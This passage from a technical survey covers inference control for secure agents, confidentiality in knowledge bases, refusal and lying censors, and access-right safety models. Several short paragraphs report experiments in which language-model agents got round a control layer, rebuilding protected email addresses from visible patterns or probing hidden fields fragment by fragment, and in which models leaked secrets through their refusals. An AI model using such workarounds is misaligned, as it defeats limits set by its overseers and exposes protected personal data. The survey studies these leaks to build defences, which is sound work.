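| Nothing | The soldiers list | Empty | The list | Refuse |
| The soldiers list | The soldiers list | The list | The list | Send |
| The soldiers list | Fuel is low | The list | The location | Refuse |

In the third case, the command centre has already sent the list to the tracking agent, so the tank can send it too. A filter for surface security would block this answer. In the fourth case, the tracking agent knows one secret, but that does not entitle it to another.

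The tank may send the list only if the tank is certain that the tracking agent already has it. If the list is missing from even one compatible history, Nec must not include it. The tracking agent must also keep what it receives. If it deletes lists after a day, a list it received last week is no longer a necessary fact.

### Doing without the underestimate

The full check can be too slow at run time, because the tank has to maintain two descriptions of each recipient's state and calculate two sets of consequences. Bonatti and colleagues therefore define a compact version, in which Nec is empty and UCn infers nothing. UViol is then always empty, and the check becomes

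OViol(h·e) = ∅

The tank refuses any answer that may help the recipient infer a secret, even if the recipient already knows that secret.

The compact version of a correct approximation is also correct (Theorem 6.2), because an empty underestimate cannot include too much and the other parts stay the same. A history that passes the compact check also passes the full one (Theorem 6.3), because both checks use the same OViol, and an empty OViol is a subset of any UViol.

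The converse of Theorem 6.3 fails. In the third case above, the compact check blocks the soldiers list because sending it may reveal it, even though the recipient already has it. The check makes no difference in the other three cases, since the tank refuses those answers anyway. In general, the only answers it blocks unnecessarily are those that would repeat or support a secret the recipient certainly knows.

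The compact check closely resembles the rule that the recipient must never be able to infer a secret. Even a silent agent could break that rule, but OViol counts only inferences from new conditions. If the command centre reveals the tank's location, the tank can still report its ammunition, as long as this does not help the tracking agent infer a secret.

Bonatti and colleagues present compaction as a way to save time and memory, but it also makes the guarantee depend on fewer assumptions. The developer no longer has to be right about what the recipient certainly knows, which removes one of the two ways a wrong model causes leaks.

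### Can anyone tell whether the model is correct?

Theorem 6.1 requires the tank's approximate model of the tracking agent to be correct, so incomplete knowledge remains a problem. Whether the model is correct depends on the tracking agent's actual histories, stored facts and inferences, most of which the tank cannot observe. Bonatti and colleagues leave it to the designer to ensure that the model is correct.

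The designer needs only limits rather than exact knowledge, and some limits are easy to get right. The tank's own record of its conversation is always a correct description of the history, and an empty underestimate is always correct. New and OCn are difficult because they require an upper limit on what the tracking agent may come to store and infer. Testing the tracking agent can reveal an inference missing from the model, but it cannot show that there are no others.

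The developer can set an upper limit that is certain to be correct by putting every condition in New and letting OCn infer every secret from every condition. OViol then always contains all the secrets, so the tank has to refuse every answer, even an empty one, unless it is sure that the recipient already knows every secret. A useful model has to leave out some inferences, and a secret may leak if the recipient can make one of them. Adding an inference to OCn closes one possible leak, but the tank may then have to refuse another kind of question.

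Developers will find it hard to add an inference from facts they have never heard of. Suppose the tracking agent can work out the location from a distance calculation that has no counterpart in the tank's language. To meet the correctness conditions, the model would still have to infer the location, either from no facts at all or from facts that the tracking agent doesn't actually use. In practice, a developer who doesn't know about the calculation won't add such an inference, and the model will be incorrect without anyone noticing.

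The inference that a protector overlooks can be an ordinary one, as an experiment with language-model agents shows. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) tested a control layer that withheld protected e-mail addresses from tool-using agents. In 4 of 1,065 trials, an agent's final answer still contained a protected address. The agent had reconstructed it from a person's name and the pattern of addresses at that domain, which it was allowed to see. In another case, an agent searched the hidden address field for one fragment after another and reported how many records matched. The control layer corresponds to the tank here, and the agent to the recipient. The control layer withheld the addresses but did not account for what the agent could infer without them.

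Having a language model estimate what the recipient knows does not solve the problem. In *Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest frontier model tested as a defender, correctly estimated an attacker's prior knowledge less than half the time.

A different response is to drop the requirement of correctness. Krümpelmann and Kern-Isberner (2012), in *Agent-based Epistemic Secrecy*, define secrecy from the defending agent's point of view. An agent preserves secrecy if, by its own beliefs about the others, none of its actions leads anyone to believe a secret. Secrets can differ in strength. In their example, a married man is having an affair with a colleague. His wife must not even suspect the affair, while the colleague merely must not be sure that he has children. They argue that stricter definitions require the defender to have complete information about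 the attacker, which they consider unrealistic, and impossible if two agents want to keep secrets from each other.

An agent can check this kind of secrecy because the definition refers only to its own beliefs. But a tank that wrongly believed the tracking agent could not reason at all would satisfy the definition while revealing its own location. The objection about complete information is also weaker against Bonatti and colleagues' approach, which only requires errors to be on the safe side, so two agents can each have a cautious, incomplete model of the other.

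### What users know about a knowledge base

Bonatti returned to the problem a decade later with Luigi Sauro, this time for ontologies. An ontology describes a field in a formal language, combining facts about individuals with general rules. Bonatti and Sauro (2013), in *A Confidentiality Model for Ontologies*, start from the most common criterion, which is that no secret should follow logically from what a knowledge base publishes. They describe three ways to defeat it:

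- *Facts from elsewhere.* A knowledge base hides the fact that John is a cancer patient. It publishes that "user123" is one, and that John and user123 have the same social security number. Since no two people share a number, John is user123.
- *Gaps in complete data.* A company publishes a list of its employees and their departments but removes every mention of membership in a secret department. The employees who seem to have no department must be the ones who work there.
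- *Nonsense words.* It is secret that every vehicle in a certain convoy is unarmed. An attacker asks whether every vehicle in the convoy that is also a "blorp" is unarmed. The knowledge base contains no rules about blorps, so it can only prove this by proving the secret.

The last two attacks use knowledge about the knowledge base itself, which Bonatti and Sauro call metaknowledge. They represent it as the set PKB of all knowledge bases that the user considers possible. A second set, BK, contains the user's ordinary background knowledge about the world. Let f(K) be the part of a knowledge base K that the user can see. The filter f is secure for the actual knowledge base KB if, for every secret s, there is some K in PKB such that

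f(K) = f(KB) and s ∉ Cn(K ∪ BK)

The user cannot rule out that the real knowledge base is K, and K does not imply the secret even when the user adds everything in BK. The employee list fails this test because every employee has exactly one department, so only one possible knowledge base produces the published list, and it contains the secrets.

The developer rarely knows exactly what a user knows, but can safely overestimate it by making BK larger and PKB smaller. By Bonatti and Sauro's Proposition 2, a filter that is secure against this better-informed user is also secure against the real one. The K that protects a secret from the better-informed user is also possible for the real user, who has fewer facts to combine with it. In the standard logic used here, extra facts never remove conclusions, so the gap in Theorem 6.1 does not arise. The developer also doesn't need an underestimate, because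 Bonatti and Sauro assume that the user knows none of the secrets at the start.

They also give a method for constructing a secure filter. For each statement the knowledge base might contain, a "censor" checks whether either possible reply, "true" or "not known to be true", would let the user infer a secret when combined with the earlier replies. If so, the filter leaves the statement out. Otherwise, it handles the statement truthfully. The censor has to check both replies because a filter that hid statements only when the correct reply was dangerous would reveal information by hiding them.

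The order in which the filter handles statements determines which harmless facts the user loses. Suppose the company has a sales department, a repairs department and a secret one. If the filter starts with the list of employees, it can publish all of them and then everyone who works in sales. For anyone else, the reply "not in repairs" would reveal that they work in the secret department, so the filter also hides who works in repairs. If it starts with the departments instead, it can publish the staff of both sales and repairs, but it must then leave the members of the secret department off the employee list.

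The second version also shows how an overestimate that is too small can leak the secret. Someone who has heard that Ann works for the company notices that she is missing from the list and infers where she works. The filter prevents this only if the developer's description of the user's background knowledge includes the fact that Ann is an employee. Bonatti and Sauro acknowledge that actual confidentiality depends on defining this knowledge carefully, and they advise developers to include all relevant public ontologies and describe the regularities in their data as fully as possible.

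Bonatti, Petrova and Sauro followed this advice in SOVGen, a prototype described in *Optimized Construction of Secure Knowledge-Base Views*. They tested it on artificial health records, most of them with 200 facts, and used SNOMED CT, a medical terminology with about 300,000 concepts, as the user's background knowledge. Rules supplied the metaknowledge. One rule is that a patient whose record lists the drug phenytoin has some form of epilepsy, so hiding the epilepsy requires hiding the drug. The rules treat some highly probable links as certain, which is an error on the safe side. SOVGen accepts only rules with a single conclusion, so a developer can replace a conclusion such as "one of these three diseases" with one particular disease, which is safe but hides more of the record.

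### Later methods and their assumptions

Many later methods assume a less capable attacker. Bonatti reviews several in *A False Sense of Security* (2023) and warns that their rigorous proofs may mislead the people who adopt them. For example, *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* (2015) still requires that no secret follow from the answers. Bonatti argues that such methods protect secrets only if attackers do not know the protection algorithm, or at least do not know the ontology's general rules, and that attackers usually know both. *CQE in Description Logics Through Instance Indistinguishability* (2020) uses the stronger criterion that a knowledge base with secrets must look like one without them, but it leaves out the user's metaknowledge and so is vulnerable to some of the attacks from 2013. Bonatti recommends that every method state its assumptions about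 attackers.

*Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (Cima, Lembo and colleagues, 2024) allows more precise policies, such as "if the user knows that a patient is in hospital, the user must also know that the patient has consented to disclosure". There are often several ways to publish as much as possible without breaking the policy, and the system answers yes only if all of them support that answer. Cima, Lembo and colleagues prove that this method is secure for questions built with "and", but not for questions that contain "or".

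The tank example shows why. Suppose the tracking agent may learn the fuel level or the region but not both, and that the tank is low on fuel and in region 5. The system can obey the policy by publishing either the fuel level or the region, so neither fact follows from both options. But "the tank is low on fuel or in region 5" does follow from both, so the system confirms it. If only one of the two facts were true, the system could have confirmed that fact by itself. The tracking agent can therefore infer that both are true. Cima and colleagues restore security by answering only from the statements that all the ways of publishing have in common. In this example, the system would then refuse to confirm the "or" statement too.

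*Onto-DP* (2026) extends differential privacy, whose usual worst case is an attacker who knows every database entry except one. An attacker who can also make inferences may be able to work out the missing entry from the others, so *Onto-DP* assumes an attacker who lacks one piece of information and everything that follows from it. The developer doesn't have to estimate what the attacker has already heard, but still needs an ontology that contains the inferences the attacker can make.

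## How are the checks computed, before deployment and at run time?

To apply the worst-case rule, a program needs a model of the recipient that it can process. Bonatti and colleagues provide a small rule language in which the developer describes what the recipient may have heard, stored and inferred. An algorithm turns these rules into a table of the ways an answer could reveal a secret. The agent can test each answer against this table at run time, or the developer can test the whole agent against it before deployment. The language supports only the compact check, which does not use the underestimate.

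### Seven rules about the tracking agent

The worked example is a more realistic version of the fuel inference. A tank that is low on fuel goes to the support centre in its region and stays there for less than ten minutes. If the tracking agent learns that the tank was low on fuel at some moment in the last ten minutes, and which region it was in at that moment, it can infer the tank's current location.

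| Rule | Part of the model | Content |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | History | Any other agent may have told the tracking agent which region the tank was in at time T, at T or later. |
| r2 | History | Any other agent may have told it the tank's fuel level at time T, at T or later. |
| r3 | History | The tank may have told it a fuel level if the tank's own record contains that answer. |
| r4 | History | The tank may have told it any fuel level 60 minutes ago or earlier. |
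| r5 | State | The tracking agent may store anything that anyone has told it. |
| r6 | Consequences | If it stores a low fuel level and a region for the same time T, and T is at most ten minutes ago, it may infer the tank's current location. |
| r7 | Secrets | The tank's location at time T is secret if T is now. |

Written out, with times in minutes, r6 is

B(location at now = P) ← B(fuel at T = L) ∧ B(region at T = R) ∧ T ≥ now − 10 ∧ L = low

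where B(f) means that the tracking agent may store or infer the fact f.

Most of these rules are deliberately cautious. The tank does not know whom the tracking agent talks to, so r1 and r2 exclude only reports about the future. The tank deletes its record of an answer after an hour, so r4 allows for any fuel report it might have sent earlier. Under r5, the tracking agent may keep everything it hears forever. A developer who was sure that the agent discards data after half an hour could add that as a condition. The tank might then be able to answer more questions, but if the developer were wrong, data could leak.

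### The table of possible violations

The compilation algorithm works backwards from each secret. It repeatedly replaces something the tracking agent may believe with the conditions of a rule that could have led to that belief. It stops when only comparisons and searches of the tank's own record are left. In the example, it proceeds as follows:

1. By r7, the belief to prevent is the tank's current location.
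2. By r6, the tracking agent may infer this if it stores a low fuel level and a region for the same time T, at most ten minutes ago.
3. By r5, used twice, it may store these facts if some agent told it the fuel level and some agent told it the region.
4. By r3, the tank may have reported the fuel level if its record contains that answer. By r1, another agent may have reported the region.

The resulting table entry contains the recipient (the tracking agent), the secret (the current location) and a condition. The condition is that, for some T ≥ now − 10, the tank's record contains an answer reporting low fuel for T and another agent may have reported the region for T. The second requirement can always be true as long as there is another agent.

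The fuel report in step 4 has two other possible explanations. Under r4, the tank sent it at least an hour ago, but such a message cannot contain a reading from the last ten minutes, so the algorithm discards this explanation. Under r2, another agent sent it, in which case the tank's answers do not contribute to the leak.

By Theorem 9.1, this backward search finds exactly the secrets in OViol, the overestimate from the compact check. These are the secrets that some chain of rules connects to the tank's latest answer. The tank therefore does not have to list all 2^n combinations of the n facts that the tracking agent may store.

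The seven rules have a gap that the paper does not mention. If the tank reports its current location, the check lets the answer through because the table has no entry for it. When we work backwards, r5 requires some agent to have told the tracking agent the location, but r1 to r4 cover only messages about regions and fuel levels. The check also lets the tank report its own region, because r1 covers only other agents. The model is correct only if the tank's program never sends its current location or its region.

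To close the gap, the developer can extend r3 from fuel levels to all facts. Under the extended r3, the tracking agent may have heard anything the tank has a record of sending. Compilation then adds entries for three more cases: the tank reports its location, it reports its region while another agent reports low fuel, or it reports both its region and low fuel itself. The first entry serves as a surface-security filter.

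### Testing an answer at run time

Before the tank sends an answer to the tracking agent, the dynamic check does the following:

1. Add the answer to the tank's record for the moment, with the current time.
2. For each table entry about the tracking agent, look for values that satisfy the condition.
3. If such values exist and the condition uses the new answer, add the entry's secret to a list.
4. Remove the answer from the record and return the list.

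The tank sends the answer only if the list is empty. At 12:00, with the original seven rules, three possible answers give these results:

| Proposed answer | Does it satisfy the condition? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel was low at 11:55 | Yes | Refuse |
| Fuel was low at 11:45 | No, the reading is 15 minutes old | Send |
| Fuel was normal at 11:55 | No, the level is not low | Send |

By Theorem 9.2, the list is exactly the set OViol that would result from the answer. Any false alarm or missed leak therefore comes from the developer's model, not from the algorithm.

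Two recent systems for controlling access to data and tools work similarly. *PIMENTO* (2026) starts from contextual integrity, a theory that judges whether a flow of information is appropriate by factors such as who sends it, who receives it and why. A language model translates the privacy rules into database views with blanks for these details. When a physician wants to share records with a resident, for example, the system fills in the blanks and calculates which patients' data the rules allow the physician to share. If the translation is faithful, the system releases exactly the permitted data. This guarantee covers only the data released, while the tank's table also covers what the recipient may infer.

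*AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* applies rules to the trace of an agent's actions, such as reading a spreadsheet, summarising it and sending the summary as a message. The analyser raises an error if a rule matches the trace. This is much like matching a table entry to the tank's record, except that the rules describe dangerous sequences of actions.

### Why the run-time check finishes

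The static problem is undecidable because of the tank's program, which the dynamic check never examines. Even if the tank simulates a Turing machine, the dynamic check uses only one answer, a finite record and the table.

But that alone does not make the run-time check decidable. No exact run-time check is possible for a tracking agent that receives a number n and runs program n, as the earlier examples of unrestricted reasoning showed. In the rule language, the developer has to replace such a recipient with a simpler, more dangerous one. For this agent, the developer would have to write that any number may reveal the location, and the tank would then send no numbers.

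Bonatti and colleagues call the table bounded if there is some k such that no entry has more than k variables. They show that the dynamic check then runs in time polynomial in the size of the record and the size of the table. With n candidate values for each variable, there are at most n^k combinations to try for each entry.

They consider boundedness a mild condition, since conditions with more than about 100 variables are rare in practice. However, a polynomial can still be enormous, as a hundred variables with a thousand candidates each have 10^300 combinations. The tank's check is fast because its only entry searches the record once and only the new answer matters, rather than because of boundedness.

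As written, the algorithm goes through every solution of a condition, and there can be infinitely many because a message may arrive at any time after the tank sends it. Finding one solution that uses the new answer is enough to decide whether to refuse.

### Rules that use their own conclusions

The bound assumes that the table exists, but with some rules the compilation never finishes. Suppose the tank is in a convoy and answers questions about the order and positions of the vehicles. The developer adds this rule: if the tracking agent believes that vehicle x is directly behind vehicle y, and believes it knows where y is, it may infer where x is. The rule is recursive, which means that it can use its own conclusions as conditions. Working backwards from the tank's location, the algorithm finds these possibilities:

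- The tank reported that it is behind vehicle 1, and where vehicle 1 is.
- It reported that it is behind vehicle 1 and that vehicle 1 is behind vehicle 2, and where vehicle 2 is.
- It reported the order of the first three vehicles ahead of it, and where vehicle 3 is.

The list goes on forever, and each entry has more variables than the one before, so the table is infinite and no k bounds the number of variables. Bonatti and colleagues' definitions allow such rules, and their 1999 report states no condition that excludes them. They propose to compile the table in polynomial time with XSB, a logic-programming system that stores intermediate results to avoid deriving them again. Storing results can prevent endless repetition, but no finite table can list infinitely many different conditions.

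Only rules about consequences can cause this problem. Rules about the recipient's state depend only on its history, and rules about its history depend only on the tank's record. A developer can therefore guarantee a finite table by making sure no consequence rule depends on its own conclusion, directly or through other rules.

If the recipient does reason recursively, there are two safe options. One is to replace the recursive rule with a broader, non-recursive one, such as "knowing where any vehicle is may reveal where the tank is". The table then needs only one entry for the rule, but more answers are blocked. The other is to skip the table and derive conclusions from the record at run time. This process ends because a record of a convoy names finitely many vehicles. But if the rules can also do arithmetic, they can keep producing new numbers, and the process may never end. Recursive rules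 that can add and subtract one can simulate any program, so the run-time check would again be undecidable. Stopping after chains of ten vehicles would be unsafe, since the tracking agent might follow a chain of eleven.

### Checking the agent before deployment

For the static check, the developer also writes rules that overestimate the tank's own future behaviour. The algorithm then tests each table entry as follows:

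1. Assume that one of the tank's answers in the entry's condition is the latest one, which the tank is sending now.
2. Replace each search of the record with the developer's rules about which answers the tank may send.
3. Check whether the comparisons that remain can all be true together. If they can, keep the entry.

The tank passes if no entries are left. Bonatti and colleagues work through two versions of it.

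In the first version, the tank reports a fuel level only if the reading is at least 11 minutes old. The developer's rule, r8, is that every fuel report has T ≤ now − 11, but the table entry requires T ≥ now − 10. No T satisfies both, so the algorithm removes the entry, and the tank passes and needs no run-time check for the tracking agent.

**Readings at least 7 minutes old.** The second version of the tank may report readings that are only 7 minutes old, so T ≤ now − 7. The two conditions then have common solutions:

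now − 10 ≤ T ≤ now − 7

For example, the tank might report at 12:00 that its fuel was low at 11:52. If another agent provides the region for 11:52, the tracking agent can infer where the tank is. The entry therefore stays, and the tank fails the check.

With a minimum age of d minutes, the tank passes the check if and only if d is greater than 10, so the result depends heavily on the ten minutes in r6. If refuelling sometimes takes 15 minutes, the first version still passes, but a reading that is 11 minutes old can reveal where the tank is.

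By Theorem 6.5, an agent is data secure if the model of the recipient is correct, the developer's description covers every possible history of the agent, and every history it covers passes the approximate check. This holds because the agent's real histories are among those that pass. By Theorem 6.6, such an agent would also pass every dynamic check, but some agents that would always pass the dynamic check fail the static one. The second version of the tank might be one of them, if its fuel never happens to be low when the tracking agent asks.

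The static check always finishes if the table is finite. This is consistent with the proof that no algorithm can check every agent, because the static check does not verify the developer's description. For agents that simulate Turing machines, no algorithm can determine in general whether a rule such as "this agent never reports its location" is correct.

A developer can avoid this by making the rule true by construction. If every fuel report has to pass through one function that discards readings less than 11 minutes old, r8 holds regardless of what the rest of the program does.

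When a developer combines the two checks, the dynamic check tests only the entries that the static check has kept. The first version of the tank has none, while the second keeps its only entry, so combining the checks saves no testing. An agent with hundreds of entries might keep a few dozen. Bonatti and colleagues note that the combination usually makes the agent more cooperative than a static check alone does. For example, the second version of the tank can go into service and send most of its reports, because the dynamic check blocks only reports of low fuel from the last ten minutes.

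### When a refusal reveals the secret

In the 12:00 example, the tank refuses to report its fuel level at 11:55 if the level was low, but reports it if it was normal. A tracking agent that knows how the check works can therefore conclude from a refusal that fuel was low. Together with the region, that reveals where the tank is.

The guarantee for correct approximations does not prevent this. If the tank stays silent, there is no answer to test against the definition of data security. A refusal counts as an answer with no facts in it, and a correct model would have to include what the tracking agent can infer from it, but rules r1 to r7 do not include this.

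The problem is easiest to see with a direct question, "Are you at the support centre?", and two possible worlds.

| Policy | The tank is at the centre | The tank is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer truthfully | "Yes" | "No" |
| Refuse only if the truthful answer reveals the secret | Refusal | "No" |
| Refuse in both worlds | Refusal | Refusal |

Under the second policy, a refusal means yes. The third policy protects the secret, but the tank also has to withhold a harmless "no".

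Database researchers call this field controlled query evaluation. A censor keeps a log of what the user knows at the start and what the answers have added, and uses it to decide how to reply to each new question. Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet studied refusals in 1983, long before *Secure Agents*. *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, by Biskup and Weibert, assumes that the user knows both the list of secrets and the censor's algorithm. As with Bonatti and Sauro's filter, security means that, for every secret, some possible database without it would have given the same answers.

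If a database can answer every question with "true" or "false", a censor need only test both replies and refuse to answer if either is dangerous, as Bonatti and Sauro's censor does. The user can work out in advance which questions the censor will refuse, so a refusal reveals nothing about the data.

Many databases are incomplete, and the reply "I don't know" can also reveal information. If the tank reports when it has no current fuel reading and refuses to answer only when fuel is low, a refusal reveals low fuel. If it also refuses when it has no reading, the tracking agent cannot tell these two cases apart, and the tank can still report that fuel is normal. Biskup and Weibert needed three such additional refusals in their censor's decision table, and they proved that no secure censor of this type can use fewer. Their security proof compares the real database with one that contains only the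 information in the user's log. This second database implies no secret and would have produced the same replies.

As in the cosmic-ray example, this yes-or-no protection can be weak. If the tank's fuel sensor almost never fails, anyone who sees a refusal can still infer that fuel is very probably low.

The same remedy works for the tank's table. The dynamic check can test every fuel level the tank might have reported, not only the true one, and refuse if any of them would reveal a secret. "Low" fails the check for every reading from the last ten minutes, so the tank has to withhold all of those readings, including normal ones. In whole minutes, this is the 11-minute rule from the first static case. A refusal then depends only on the reading's age, which the tracking agent already knows because it chose the time.

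Passing the static check does not guarantee this. For example, suppose a tank reports recent readings only when its fuel is not low. It passes because the table entry requires a recent report of low fuel, which this tank never sends. But when the tank sends no report, an observer can infer that its fuel is low, which it is supposed to hide.

### Refusing, lying and combining the two

A censor can also lie, as Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian proposed for databases in 1995. If the tank always denies being at the support centre, it gives the same answer whether or not it is there, and the tracking agent has no refusal from which to infer anything. *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2002) compares refusal, lying and a combination of the two in a single framework.

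Lying has a weakness that affects the tank. Suppose the tracking agent knows that the tank is at one of ten places, and each possible location is secret. The agent asks about each place in turn.

| Method | First eight questions | Last two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Refuses each time | Refuses both times |
| Lying | "No" each time | No safe answer |
| Combination | "No" each time | Refuses both times |

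After eight denials, two places are left. If the tank denies being at the ninth, the tracking agent concludes that it is at the tenth. If the tank says it is at the ninth, the tracking agent believes it. Either way, the tracking agent believes a forbidden fact, though that belief may be false. A censor that only lies must therefore never let the user learn that at least one of the secrets is true. Here the tracking agent knew from the start that at least one was true, so lying cannot work. If only two of the ten places were secret, lying could work, but the tank would also have to deny being at "one of the two".

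The combined method answers truthfully if that is safe, lies if only the truth would reveal a secret, and refuses if both the truth and the lie would. The user can predict when it will refuse from the log and the list of secrets, so a refusal again reveals nothing about the data. In the example, the combined method answers eight questions that a refusing censor would not, and at most one of those answers is a lie.

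Even one lie can do harm, though. If the tank is really at the third place, the tracking agent now believes it is at the ninth or tenth and may send fuel there. The agent could also discover the lie if the command centre later tells it the truth. Biskup and Weibert prefer refusal where users need reliable information, such as in hospitals and military applications. But when a censor refuses, users notice that it is withholding something.

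All three methods require the censor to determine what follows from the log. Biskup and Weibert assume that an algorithm can do this and acknowledge that none can for first-order logic in general. The censor may also have to choose which harmless answers to give up. *CQE in Description Logics Through Instance Indistinguishability* notes that there is always a censor that makes a database with secrets look like one without them, but that there may be many such censors. The method of Cima and colleagues avoids this choice. In other settings, there may be no optimal censor. *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* works out exactly when one exists for one type of censor.

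### Refusals by language models

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) found that some language models also leak secrets through their refusals. These models refuse mainly when a request touches on the secret, so an observer can infer part of it from which requests they refuse.

A refusal can even contain the secret. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) tested what models write when a protected value is already in their input and someone tries to extract it. The value appeared in the final answer in 52 of 895 trials, and in 27 of these the model quoted it while declining the request. A filter for surface security would catch such answers, but not a revealing pattern of refusals.

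Avoiding a subject can reveal as much as refusing to discuss it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked them to write a story. A second model had to match the word to one of two stories. The first model steered its story away from the subject, and the second model could detect this. Giving the first model a different idea to concentrate on shifted part of the leak to that idea. The effect disappeared in short texts such as jokes.

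A system can also hide a value but still answer queries that depend on it, as when an agent searched a hidden address field fragment by fragment. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* suggests defending against such searches by rounding the counts of matching records, requiring a minimum group size or limiting queries based on earlier ones, but it tested none of these defences. Simply banning searches on hidden fields would also block legitimate rules that use those fields to decide which records a user may see. A censor with a log would account for earlier counts, but it would need a model of how fragments combine into an address.

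## Which restricted systems can always be verified, and at what cost?

The table-based static check relies on the developer's description of the tank, and no algorithm can confirm such descriptions for every program. An algorithm that never misses a leak or raises a false alarm is possible only for simpler systems or more limited questions. Since the 1970s, researchers have identified several kinds of system that have such an algorithm.

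The time and memory needed for verification vary widely. Some algorithms take time proportional to the size of the system's description. Other problems are NP-complete, so a proposed leak is easy to check but may be hard to find. PSPACE-complete problems can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the description, but all known algorithms can take exponential time. For EXPSPACE-complete problems, any algorithm needs exponential memory in the worst case.

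### Who can gain an access right?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, in *On Protection in Operating Systems*, studied how access rights spread. Their journal version appeared in 1976. They describe a system by an access matrix, which has a row for each subject (an active party, such as an agent) and a column for each object (a file or another subject). Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. Part of the matrix for the tank example might look like this:

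| | Tank | Route file |
|---|---|---|
| Command centre | Set speed | Own, read |
| Tracking agent | Order repairs | None |

Commands change the matrix. A command first checks that certain rights are present and then performs one or more operations. An operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. One command might be "if x owns file f, enter 'read' for y and f".

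The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can enter a given right into a cell that lacks it. Here the answer for "read" is yes, because the command centre can share the route file with the tracking agent. This sharing may be intended, so Harrison and colleagues advise removing trusted subjects from the matrix before asking the question. Without the command centre, nobody owns the file and the tracking agent cannot gain access.

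Safety is undecidable in general because the matrix can hold a Turing machine's tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject that owns the next one. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the head is there, the machine's control state. When the head moves beyond the last cell, a command creates a subject and marks it as the new end of the tape. A particular right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. Harrison and colleagues also encode a universal Turing machine, which can run any other, to obtain a single fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can decide safety for every starting matrix.

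The problem becomes decidable if each command performs only one operation. Such a command can create a subject but cannot give it any rights at the same time. New subjects are therefore interchangeable, and one of them can do whatever several could do to cause a leak. With g kinds of right, S subjects and O objects at the start, a shortest sequence of commands leading to a leak passes through at most

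4 × 2^(g(S + 1)(O + 2))

different configurations. For two agents, one file and two kinds of right, this is about 4.3 billion, since agents count as objects too. The journal version showed that the problem is NP-complete.

The restriction to one operation per command excludes most real systems, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two. Harrison and colleagues call the restricted systems "not terribly realistic".

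### Two errors in the classic paper

Three decades later, Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, reported two errors that textbooks and later research had overlooked.

One is in the proof that the one-operation problem belongs to NP. The proof ignores commands that delete rights or destroy objects, reasoning that commands can only test whether a right is present, so removing one cannot make anything new possible. But suppose an agent has the right r over itself, one command deletes r and another enters it. Running them in that order counts as a leak, because the cell lacked r just before the second command. Without the deletion, the cell would already contain r, so entering it would not be a leak.

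Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof by bounding the number of deletions and destructions in a shortest leaking sequence. In the example with two agents and one file, the original bound was 25 commands, and the largest bound in the corrected proof is 52. The problem is still NP-complete.

The other error concerns whether a right can leak to one *particular* object. Harrison and colleagues claimed that they could reduce this question to their general one by marking the object with a special right and adding a command that reacts to the mark. Tripunitara and Li found five flaws in this method. For example, if a program destroys a configuration file and creates it again, the mark disappears, and the method can miss a real leak. Even a correct reduction in this direction would not show that the narrower question is undecidable, so Tripunitara and Li reduced the general question to the narrower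 one. They ask the narrower question about every existing object and about one that does not exist yet. The right can leak somewhere if and only if one of the answers is yes, so the narrower question is undecidable too.

These errors led Tripunitara and Li to question the definition of a leak. A leak puts a right where it did not exist before, but "before" could mean just before the command or at the start. They prefer the second meaning, which they think Harrison and colleagues probably intended. Under that reading, deleting r and then restoring it is not a leak, and the original NP proof is correct, but safety in general remains undecidable.

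Data security uses the other reading, since it compares what the tracking agent can infer just before and just after each answer. Suppose the tank persuades the tracking agent that its correct guess about the location is wrong, and later confirms the guess. The confirmation violates data security even though the tracking agent ends up knowing no more than it did at the start. This seems right, because the confirmation restores knowledge the tracking agent had lost.

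### Fixed rules for passing on rights

The take-grant model, also from the 1970s, allows agents to create any number of objects but fixes the rules for passing on rights. It represents a system as a graph, with an arrow from x to y labelled with the rights that x has over y. There are four rules:

- *Take.* If x has the right "take" over y, x can acquire any right that y has.
- *Grant.* If x has the right "grant" over y, x can give y any right that x has.
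- *Create.* An agent can create a new object or agent and have rights over it.
- *Remove.* An agent can give up its rights over something.

Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder showed in 1977 that an algorithm can decide, in time proportional to the size of the graph, whether a right can spread. In the simplest case, everything in the graph is an agent, and a right can spread from one agent to another if and only if a chain of "take" and "grant" arrows connects them. The arrows may point either way, because cooperating agents can create a go-between to pass a right in the opposite direction.

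The drawback is that developers cannot write their own rules. If the tracking agent has the "take" right over the command centre, it can acquire the right to set the tank's speed, and developers cannot add a rule that limits it to taking repair rights. Less drastic restrictions can also allow verification. An algorithm can verify an early scheme in which owners control access to their objects, with a running time that grows with the cube of the input size.

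Access rights are only part of the tank's problem, however, because they do not cover what the tracking agent can infer.

### Checking a whole system or finding one safe plan

In *Policy Compliance in Collaborative Systems*, Kanovich, Rowe and Scedrov consider agents that share a goal but do not want to share everything they know. In their model, a configuration is a collection of facts, which may include several copies of the same fact. Each fact is either public or private to one agent. An action removes some facts and adds others, but it can involve only public facts and the private facts of the agent performing it.

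An inference can also be an action. For example, if the tracking agent has the tank's fuel level and region, one of its actions might add the tank's location to the agent's private facts.

Each agent lists the *critical* configurations that it wants to avoid. The list can distinguish current information from old information. In an example from Kanovich and colleagues, Alice does not mind if Bob learns her old password, as long as he does not have the current one. The tank could treat its old positions in the same way. There are three ways to comply with such a policy:

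- *System compliance:* no sequence of actions leads to a critical configuration. This suits competing companies that do not trust each other.
- *Weak plan compliance:* a particular plan avoids critical configurations as long as everyone follows it. A diner relies on this when handing a credit card to a waiter, who could write down the number but normally doesn't.
- *Plan compliance:* the plan also protects agents from those who abandon it. If an agent stops at any point in the plan, the others cannot reach a configuration that is critical for that agent.

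System compliance is the strongest of these guarantees and the only one that an algorithm can always check. Deciding whether a system complies and, if so, whether the agents can reach their goal is EXPSPACE-complete. It is undecidable whether there is a compliant or weakly compliant plan that reaches the goal.

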